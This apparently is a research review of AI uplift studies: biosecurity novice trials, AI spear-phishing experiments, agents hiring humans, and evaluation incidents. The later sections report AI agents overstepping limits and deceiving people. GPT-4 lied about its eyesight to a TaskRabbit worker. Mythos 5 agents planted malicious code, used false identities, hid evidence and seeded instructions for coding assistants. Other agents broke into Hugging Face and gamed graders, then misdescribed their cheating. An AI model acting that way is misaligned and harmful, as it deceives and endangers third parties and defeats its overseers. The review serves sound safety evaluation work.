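None of these differences was statistically significant, though cell culture came closest, with a P-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of the other group, with a P-value of 0.025. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so one result at that level is only suggestive. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average.

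### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core sequence, too few to measure precisely how AI affected completion. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

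Other people had also expected more successes. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast success rate was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. They overestimated both the novices and the AI.

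Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. They chose this analysis after the low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a finding.

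The researchers also divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at every step except the last step of cloning. The steps within a task aren't independent, so this evidence is closer to four comparisons than to 22. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to show up again at every later step.

The successes were also concentrated in a few people. Active Site describes the chance of completing the core sequence as the product of the chances for the three tasks. In the internet group that product is 0.553 × 0.184 × 0.118, or about 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed the sequence. Part of the gap comes from the design, since only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. Yet the product for cloning and virus production alone is 2.2%, still well below 6.6%, so some participants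 must have been much more capable than others.

Participants who scored higher on a reasoning test did better at cell culture, and a biosecurity expert would worry more about them than about the average novice. But AI didn't appear to help them more than it helped the rest.

### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may be better than text for teaching skills such as sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The AI group sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of its members never uploaded an image. People who used the models more didn't do significantly better at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped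 them.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to check whether the novices knew what to do and lacked only the manual skill. Their analysis, by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, concentrated on choosing the pieces of DNA to join, a part of the cloning task that takes place entirely on a computer.

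Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 27 used a wrong combination of DNA pieces in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 had requested the correct materials, so 44 seemed to have failed at the bench, but many people had also requested wrong pieces of DNA.

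If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed cloning (32% instead of 16%). This is probably too optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Even so, the models' mistakes seem to explain a good part of what looked like a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better, so a repeat trial could well find more uplift. Manual skill would still matter, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed.

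### Questions answered at a computer

Experts had expected more from AI partly because of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving practical problems in virology. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick all the correct ones. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. It remained unclear whether a novice could use that ability to do laboratory work, as Luca Righetti, a co-author of the laboratory trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026).

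In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices this test and seven other sets of biology tasks, all done on a computer. One group of ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through question sets over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. A second group of 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience typically did one long task each, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models were of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

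Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is an odds ratio, so it slightly overstates the increase in accuracy, from about 5% to just over 17%. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts scored 22.2% without AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, they scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%. The experts were somewhat disadvantaged because they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

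The models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI help. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with AI. Novices with AI did better on Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 27.8% compared with 21.1% for the best model alone.

AI gave novices no advantage on one long virology task, where they scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper for this task, and they think this removed most of the need for AI. The paper seems to have been a good substitute for a model. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help.

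### Why the two studies disagree

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. One likely reason is that people in the computer study could hand in the model's answer. Copying would frequently have been their best strategy, since the models alone often outscored the novices who used them. Participants in the laboratory study had to turn the model's advice into actions and work out what had gone wrong when an experiment failed. A novice may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

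The participants also differed in how well they could use AI. Some people in the computer study had experience testing models and writing prompts, whereas the laboratory participants had a four-hour introduction.

Small gains compound over a chain of steps, so the length of the laboratory work doesn't explain the result by itself. Suppose AI raises the chance of passing each of six steps from 60% to 70%. The chance of passing all six then rises from 4.7% to 11.8%. But if everyone has only a 10% chance of passing one of the steps, with or without AI, the rates fall to 0.8% and 1.7%. A trial with 153 people couldn't detect that difference. A bottleneck can therefore hide a real benefit at the other steps, and that benefit would reappear if someone found a way round the bottleneck.

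Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test poorly predicted how much o3 and similar models would help novices in the laboratory. A low score wouldn't have been reassuring either. In one study, novices with only the internet scored 5.1% on the test, while in the other, 55% of such novices succeeded at cell culture and 12% at virus production. The studies involved different people, and the test covers harder problems than the laboratory tasks did, but evidently a person can do some of this work without being able to answer an expert's questions about it.

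### How strong is the hands-on bottleneck?

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is weak protection against misuse. People who expect little danger from novices often point to "tacit knowledge", know-how that comes from experience and is hard to write down, but the paper objects that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while diagnosing unfamiliar failures takes years. It argues that the simplest path to misuse needs only the basic skills.

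The laboratory trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned cell culture without a teacher. But more than 80% of each group failed at cloning, and more than 80% failed at virus production, after up to 156 hours in a fully supplied laboratory. Basic skills may be easy to learn separately but hard to combine. The trial also lasted only eight weeks. Someone with a serious purpose could work for longer, and some participants might have finished with a few more months.

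Brent and McKelvey (2025) had already concluded in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could guide motivated users towards developing biological weapons. They based this on the quality of the guidance, whereas the trial tested what ordinary novices did with it. Both findings could be right if a few unusually able and determined people can follow advice that most others cannot, and the concentration of successes in the trial gives this some support.

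Machines may replace some of the manual skill that novices lack. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments with DNA. The person making the request needs much less practical skill. Other people still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations didn't involve living cells or animals. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents can design DNA sequences and program laboratory robots, and found that they matched or exceeded the experts they were compared with. When novices have access to such equipment, protection depends less on their lack of manual skill and more on what the laboratory's operators are willing to run.

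High success rates in a trial like this one could also overstate the danger. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused disease outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's results. Their median estimate was 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The forecasters evidently thought that laboratory skill matters, but that a fivefold increase in novices' success would raise the overall risk much less than fivefold.

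### Tests of newer models

The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. During the trial itself, companies released four new frontier models. A company usually releases a model days or a few weeks after finishing it, so Righetti proposes in the METR post that researchers run large trials about twice a year and use them to check the quicker tests. This works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do for a model whose weights anyone can download.

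In the meantime, companies mostly rely on smaller studies. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The comparison group had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This is a useful change to the design because it measures what a new model adds to the AI people can already get. But the trial was small, covered only one virus and didn't produce statistically significant results. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

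OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card, the safety document published with the model, includes several tests of the model on its own. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts the results of unpublished experiments and another that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it can carry out. Such tests can show that a model has improved since 2025, but not whether a novice could use the improvement.

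In a 2026 Anthropic trial, PhD-level biologists wrote significantly better plans with Claude Mythos Preview than with only the internet, though none of the plans was fully workable. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons. That judgement concerns skilled teams like these, so trials with novices have little bearing on it.

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a large randomised trial in cybersecurity to test how much AI helps non-expert attackers. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

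Nobody has yet published a repeat of the 2025 laboratory trial with current models. After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts look low if the models' wrong advice hurt novices' results as much as the later analysis suggests.

### Help from other people

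The laboratory trial prevented one form of capability substitution, getting help from other people. Hong and colleagues blocked email, messaging apps and chatrooms for both groups, and participants could read online forums but couldn't post questions. The aim was to simulate a novice working without outside help. This was sensible because the result depended on nine successes, so a few participants with knowledgeable friends could have changed it.

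The trial therefore estimated how much AI improves a novice's own laboratory work, but couldn't measure delegation. A person outside the trial could ask an expert, pay someone to do part of the work or recruit a partner. AI might make this easier by helping a novice see which step is beyond them and explain to someone else what they need.

The trial's figures suggest how much one helper could matter. Participants didn't need their own cloned DNA for virus production, because the researchers supplied what it required, and everyone who completed virus production had also succeeded at cell culture. If someone else had done the cloning for every participant, 14 people in the AI group would have finished the core sequence instead of four, and nine in the internet group instead of five. The AI group would have moved from slightly behind to ahead, with 18% finishing compared with 12%, though that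 difference isn't statistically significant either.

Real delegation would be harder than this calculation assumes. A potential helper might refuse, ask what the work is for or report the request, and each person told about a plan makes discovery more likely. A future trial could measure some of this with a harmless project by letting half of each group seek outside help, then recording how many people agreed to give it and what they asked first.

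## Studies of AI getting people to act for it

An AI agent can also get a person to supply a skill it lacks, through payment, persuasion or deception. The best-known example comes from tests of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023.

### The GPT-4 CAPTCHA test

OpenAI described the test briefly in GPT-4's system card, and Joseph Cox of Vice quoted the passage. A worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, asked whether the client was a robot that couldn't solve the CAPTCHA. GPT-4 reasoned that it shouldn't reveal what it was and claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker then provided the results.

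The researchers who ran the test, at ARC Evals (now METR), later published a much fuller record, *The TaskRabbit example*. According to that record, GPT-4 was trying to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. That required solving a CAPTCHA, and the model couldn't process images in this set-up. The researchers and the model divided the work as follows.

| Part of the task | Who supplied it |
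|---|---|
| Recognising that the model couldn't solve CAPTCHAs | Researchers, in the prompt |
| The idea of hiring a person | Researchers, in the prompt |
| TaskRabbit account, false name and $250 | Researchers |
| Operating the web browser | A researcher, following the model's commands |
| Describing the job, choosing a worker and writing the messages | GPT-4 |
| Asking the worker for more help at the login page | GPT-4, after a researcher's hint |
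| The lie about eyesight | GPT-4 |

The worker soon reported that the account was ready. When GPT-4 tried to log in, the website showed another CAPTCHA, and GPT-4 planned to pass it to a second copy of itself, which would have had the same problem. A researcher replaced this plan with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one and asked about robots only after the website showed another. After GPT-4 lied, the worker solved that one too, but the CAPTCHA had expired by the time GPT-4 returned with the answer. The researcher then ended the test, so GPT-4 never logged in.

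The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that people had given the model far more help than in the popular story. The online essay *Modern-day Ghost Stories* takes up her criticism, and ARC Evals' record supports it. GPT-4 didn't discover its own weakness, think of hiring someone or find the money. But nobody told it to lie. The false name encouraged it to pose as a person, and it came up with the excuse itself.

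It's unclear how much the lie mattered. The worker had already opened the account and solved one CAPTCHA for pay, and asked the question with a laughing reaction, so an honest answer might have made no difference. The worker helped mainly because of the payment, which was $28.64 plus a tip.

The test also provides little evidence about misuse, because a criminal sitting at the computer could solve the CAPTCHA themselves. Hiring someone matters more for an agent that works unattended, but the researchers' help weakens the evidence for that case. ARC Evals explained that it had helped the agent past seemingly trivial obstacles to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. The team dropped this practice for its next report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), and intervened only when a model refused to continue.

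### Agents that hire people

An agent can now hire people without a researcher operating the hiring website for it. RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, lets agents post jobs and pay people through software. More than 776,000 people had signed up to work, according to a company figure in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

Semafor reports one apparent success, in which an agent helping to run a convention detected that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. Unlike GPT-4 in 2023, this agent seems to have identified on its own that it needed a person's help.

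There is much less evidence that this happens often. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 job listings publicly visible on RentAHuman on 20 February. About a third (99) came through software channels instead of the website. One account typically posted a new job every 28 seconds, which suggests automation, but a person with a simple script could do the same. Agents can also post through the website, so their share of the listings could be lower or higher than a third.

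Few of these jobs led to a recorded hire. Requesters had filled 295 of the 12,049 places for workers, or 2.4%. (Mehta and Deshkumar also give a rate of 0.8%, which doesn't match their own counts.) Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 had no worker recorded. Requesters can close a listing by hand, so the label doesn't mean anyone did the job.

Some requesters may have obtained work without recording a hire. One of the researchers applied for a small social media job, did the task and sent proof, but never heard back and was never paid. An agent that took work this way could get simple tasks done for free, at least until workers noticed.

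A larger snapshot from 31 May looks similar. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Requesters had already cancelled more than half of them, and 202 were promotions, offers of services or posts that didn't ask anyone to do anything. Of the 779 real job listings, 72 labelled the requester as an agent or bot, and these came from only 20 displayed names. The labels are unreliable, since in February the site had labelled 300 of the 303 requesters as human, including everyone who posted through software.

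Three quarters of the 72 listings were for work in the physical world, compared with 45% of the listings from requesters labelled human. This difference hints at substitution, because it would be expected if agents were hiring people to do what software can't. But 30 of the 72 were for research fieldwork, so a few requesters with similar projects could account for much of the difference, and YeckehZaare treats the pattern as a hypothesis.

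Even the real jobs were often advertising. The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered himself for hire for two days and earned nothing, and the jobs he tried all promoted AI start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. When he hesitated over one, an agent put him off by sending ten messages in 24 hours and then an email. Futurism found that the typical job had become holding a sign in public, often one saying that an AI had hired its holder.

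A shortage of workers evidently doesn't limit agents here. The February listings drew tens of thousands of applications, including 79 for one that appeared to seek help getting around a login check. But applicants may not go on to do the job, and neither study followed workers to see how many would refuse once they understood a task's purpose. That refusal rate is probably the most important unknown about harmful delegation.

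### Phishing trials

A person who won't knowingly help an attacker may still be tricked into helping. Researchers usually test this by sending phishing emails and measuring the share of recipients who click a link.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial with 101 people. The researchers recruited them, mostly around universities, for what they described as a study of targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25. One group received an adapted spam email and another an email written by human experts. For the other two, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person and wrote a tailored email. In one of these two groups, a human could correct the tool's work. The tool found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases.

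The fully automated emails and the experts' emails each got 54% of recipients to click. The groups were so small that the 95% confidence interval for each rate runs from about 35% to 72%, so either kind of email could have been considerably better than the other. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a later journal paper, reports the same participants and click rates, so it is not a replication.

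In a much larger trial, published in August 2026 as *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent emails to 7,741 staff of a German university as part of its security training. One group received emails tailored by AI models. Another received emails tailored by a senior researcher with expertise in phishing, who had seven minutes per person and the same information as the models. The remaining staff received one of two generic emails.

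| Trial | Type of email | Emails sent | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Adapted spam | about 25 | 12% |
| | Human experts | about 25 | 54% |
| | AI, tailored | about 25 | 54% |
| | AI, tailored, with human corrections | about 25 | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| | Generic, by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| | AI, tailored | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| | Human expert, tailored | 100 | 24.2% |

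(The 10.0% is a share of emails sent, while the other rates in the German trial are shares of emails delivered. On that basis, it would be 10.4%.)

AI matched the experts in the first trial and did less than half as well in the second. This is partly because Heiding and colleagues' experts wrote a single email for their whole group, whereas the expert in the German trial wrote a separate one for each person. Czybik and colleagues also used small models, with no more than 14 billion parameters, because they wanted to run them on their own computers for privacy reasons. Neither trial compares a leading current model with an expert who tailors every message.

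Czybik and colleagues regard the expert's 24.2% as an upper limit on what better models might achieve. That seems too confident, since a model could write a better email than a person can in seven minutes.

The headline figures also overstate the benefit of tailoring, because the researchers could tailor emails only to people with information online, and most of the generic emails went to people without any. A fairer comparison is with six control groups of about 100 people who had information online but received generic emails. Click rates in these groups ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% and averaged about 6%. Tailoring therefore seems to have raised the click rate by about three quarters, rather than nearly tripling it.

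The setting probably explains much of the large difference in click rates between the trials, since click rates depend on the audience as much as on the model. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers were expecting emails from a study, whereas the university had warned its staff that fake phishing emails were coming and regularly trained them to spot them. Czybik and colleagues cite another large trial, of generic AI emails in companies, in which click rates exceeded 30%, particularly at smaller firms.

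### From a click to a longer deception

An attacker who needs only one person to click can make up for weak persuasion by sending more emails. If each AI email has a 10% chance of working and the chances are independent, 22 emails give a 90% chance of at least one click. The expert would need only nine emails for the same chance. But at about three cents each, the 22 AI emails cost less than a dollar, while the expert's nine would take over an hour of skilled work.

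Each extra email also gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack. If 5% of recipients would promptly report such an email, there is a 68% chance that at least one of 22 recipients would do so, and the security team could then warn the others. The trials didn't try to measure whether a click or a report would come first. The German university had set its spam filter to let the emails through, but this probably made little difference, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on them.

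Clicking a link is also a very small favour. In both trials, the link led to a harmless page, and nobody had to hand over a password, approve a payment or keep a secret. If 10% of people click, 40% of those enter a password and 20% of those also approve a second login check (the last two figures are invented), the attack works on 0.8% of recipients. That would still compromise about 26 of 3,310 people, but the same attack would rarely succeed against one particular person.

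A sustained deception can fail at any point. If an agent has to keep someone's trust through ten exchanges, with a 90% chance of getting through each, it succeeds only 35% of the time. The actual rate may be higher, because people who respond at first are likely to be more trusting than average. But it may be lower for the staff an attacker most wants to fool, such as administrators who control important accounts, because they can phone a colleague to check a request and have good reason to do so. Click rates from a general workforce can't be used to predict how a long conversation with one of these administrators would go.

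Agents may also pressure people instead of deceiving them, as one did with an open-source maintainer. Phishing trials aren't designed to detect this, because they send each person one email and the sender never has to respond to a refusal.

### Does a persuasion score predict success?

Evaluators often test persuasion separately, as Phuong and colleagues did with Gemini in 2024. If deception is only one step in a longer task, evaluators have to predict from the resulting score how well the agent will perform that step and how much the step matters to the outcome.

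There is some evidence that the quality of the writing matters. In Heiding and colleagues' comparison, the researchers judged that 25% of AI emails needed no changes in 2023, and 71% in 2024. AI emails did worse than the best human emails in 2023, with click rates of up to 44% against 79%, but matched the experts' emails in 2024. The 2023 quality figure seems to come from very few emails, and the human emails differed between the two years, so the improvement may be smaller than it appears.

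Researchers can also measure persuasion by asking people to rate messages. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked participants how suspicious they found AI-written emails and compared the answers with ratings of real phishing emails, because testing the emails on their targets would have raised serious ethical problems. Such ratings can help researchers compare messages, but they don't show how likely a message is to succeed, because people read differently when they are looking for signs of deception than when they are clearing an inbox.

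Even a good measure of persuasion can mislead if the result also depends on an earlier step, such as researching the target. In the German trial, the tailored emails worked on more than 12% of the people with a small or medium amount of information online, but on only 6.3% of those with the most, barely better than the 5% to 6% for generic emails in the same group. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, they used fewer concrete details from it, which made the emails vaguer. People with large public profiles may also be harder to fool, but the trial suggests that success depended on the quality of the research and how the model used it, as well as on the model's writing skill.

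Later steps can matter just as much. In GPT-4's CAPTCHA test, the worker kept helping after the model lied, but the login failed because the answer arrived too late. An evaluator who scored only the conversation would have recorded a success.

A low persuasion score can understate the risk, because an agent with money may not need to persuade anyone. People on RentAHuman apply for jobs without asking who is behind them or why, and GPT-4's worker opened the account after a plain request and an offer of $20. Persuasion is closer to a bottleneck when the agent needs one particular person who won't help for money, such as the only employee who can approve a transfer. A persuasion test reveals much more in that case than when any of several hundred thousand people could do the job.

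None of these trials gave the same models both a persuasion test and a longer task involving a person who could refuse, so they can't show how closely the two results agree. Such a comparison would need many models, because with only ten, the correlation between the scores would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, and a moderate correlation could easily go undetected.

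## Test runs in which agents left the intended route

In July 2026, agents in a hacking test run by AISI started deceiving real people without anyone telling them to, whereas researchers in the phishing trials asked the models to deceive people.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models, which the institute carried out to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

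Agents took at least one such action in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with the other five models. These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere, because a single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions during one long effort.

That agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. Willison (2026), quoting AISI's technical paper, describes how the agent searched the internet for words related to its task, found the project and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. It proposed a change to the project's code, researched its maintainers, and emailed them under false names. It also left instructions for AI coding assistants to find, in an attempt to get them to run the code.

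When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It then used a second invented identity to vouch for the code, and timed the message to look independent. The effort lasted about a day and a half. The agent combined persistence and social engineering with an attempt to delegate part of the work to the coding assistants.

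One agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. The runs were supposed to be separate attempts, but the agents could pass on their progress through the internet. The formula for independent attempts could underestimate the chance of success when this happens.

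All the serious attempts failed. A human maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. The agent briefly had access to that environment but did no known harm. AISI found no real-world damage, but judged that in several cases the agents had nearly succeeded, and that human vigilance had stopped them where no technical barrier reliably would have.

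The agent probably couldn't have solved the challenge this way even if the maintainer had accepted the code, because the project had nothing to do with the test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches. The incident is therefore good evidence that an agent will look for another route, but not that it will find one that works. The attempt could still have caused harm without solving the challenge, because people who installed the altered project could have run the malicious code.

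### Why the agents did it

AISI attributes the behaviour to several causes. The agents kept looking for routes their operators hadn't intended. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task's scope. The agents also had open internet access, and nobody had told them not to use it to deceive people. AISI hadn't previously been sure that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

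The faulty prompt can't fully explain this behavior, because agents in some runs left the intended route even when they had what they needed to solve the task that way. An evaluator therefore can't assume an agent will stay on the intended route just because it is open. To find out how much each factor contributed, researchers would have to repeat the task, changing one factor at a time, such as whether the agent can solve it or whether the prompt forbids contact with outsiders.

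There is some evidence that impossible tasks encourage this behaviour. *Background*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

Outside experts disagreed about how to interpret the AISI incident. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, who had also criticised the popular account of GPT-4's CAPTCHA test, said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell thought talk of AI "going rogue" obscured the decisions people made when they set up the test. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, was more worried about the agents. Hobbhahn pointed out that models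 from several developers choose unauthorised routes, even though the companies have large financial incentives to prevent it.

Mitchell's explanation fits the AISI test well, since attacking a network was the assignment and social engineering is a normal part of hacking. It fits an experiment by Irregular less well. Irregular's *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors* describes a fictional company whose agents had routine jobs such as researching documents, helping with writing and maintaining backups. In some situations, these agents took offensive cyber actions.

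The AISI incident shows that a model can start deceiving people as part of a technical task, which a test of exploit skills alone wouldn't reveal. Mythos 5 is a strong hacker, so the incident isn't an example of a weak hacker making up for a missing skill.

AISI couldn't determine when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. Inventing reviewers and hiding evidence would make sense either way, because the agent would have to convince a simulated maintainer too. What the agent believed matters a great deal for judging how it would behave outside a test, but less for judging what it can do, since it sent real messages to real people regardless.

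In another test that July, the models had a better reason to think that nothing they encountered was real. OpenAI reports that Irregular told its models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access anyway. An agent told it was offline could reasonably assume that any website it reached was part of the simulation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A few days before the AISI incident, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing models with reduced refusals on ExploitGym, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work independently worked together, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's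 HuggingFace investigation* quotes one agent reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but the task was impossible and others were doing it. When another agent proposed contacting a real person, a third vetoed it as social engineering.

These agents were also skilled at what the benchmark tested, and they used that skill to avoid the assigned tasks. The break-in is evidence of serious hacking ability, but the solutions they got from it don't show whether they could have completed those tasks.

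### How often agents try shortcuts

AISI had measured a milder form of the behaviour earlier in July. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its cyber tests and found attempts by all five models it examined.

Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, over 475 runs per model. At that sample size, each rate has a margin of error of about 2 to 3 percentage points, so the gap between the highest and lowest is probably real, but the order of the OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

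AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, although one did appear in the experiment with impossible benchmarks. AISI suspects that the details of a model's training strongly affect how often it tries. The true rates could be higher because the monitor may have missed some cases, but they are rates of attempts, not successes. As far as AISI knows, no undetected cheating has inflated its published capability results.

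Some models took shortcuts by searching the internet for solutions, others by attacking systems that weren't the target, and others by trying to get the answer from the testing software. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model tried to reach AISI's own testing systems from outside. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

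Asking the models what they had done wasn't a reliable way to detect their cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes insisted it was allowed. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

AISI checks its results by hand so that cheating doesn't make a model look more skilled than it is. This is right for measuring the tested skill, but if evaluators discard every run in which an agent leaves the intended route, they also discard evidence of capability substitution.

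### How to score an unintended solution

CAISI tested agents on CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular published flaw to produce a certain effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that in 4.8% of CAISI's logs, the agent crashed the server with a generic attack and never used the flaw. The scoring program had counted these runs as successes. CAISI now warns agents that any such attempt "will be judged a failure", according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

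That rule makes sense for comparing how well models exploit the named flaw, because without it a model that follows the instructions would be at a disadvantage against one that ignores them. But the server did stop responding, and its owner would care about that whichever flaw the attacker used. The run is evidence of danger only if the same attack would work on a real server, which may have much more capacity and better protection than a test machine.

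CAISI divides cheating into "solution contamination," which means getting information that reveals the answer, and "grader gaming," which means satisfying the scoring program without solving the intended task. These categories are useful for repairing a benchmark, but they don't separate real substitutes from tricks that work only in a test. Grader gaming includes both crashing the server and removing a check that a coding agent's program would otherwise fail. An attacker might crash a real target's server, but would gain nothing from removing the check.

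To measure danger, evaluators need to ask both whether the agent used the tested skill and whether its route would exist outside the test.

| What the agent did | Used the tested skill? | Could it work on a real target? |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up the challenge's answer online | No | No, because a real target has no published answer |
| Got the expected answer from the testing software | No | No |
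| Crashed a server without using the named flaw | No | Sometimes, depending on the server's protection |
| Broke in through a different flaw | Partly | Yes, if the target has that flaw |
| Tried to deceive a software maintainer | No | Yes, if the maintainer believes it |

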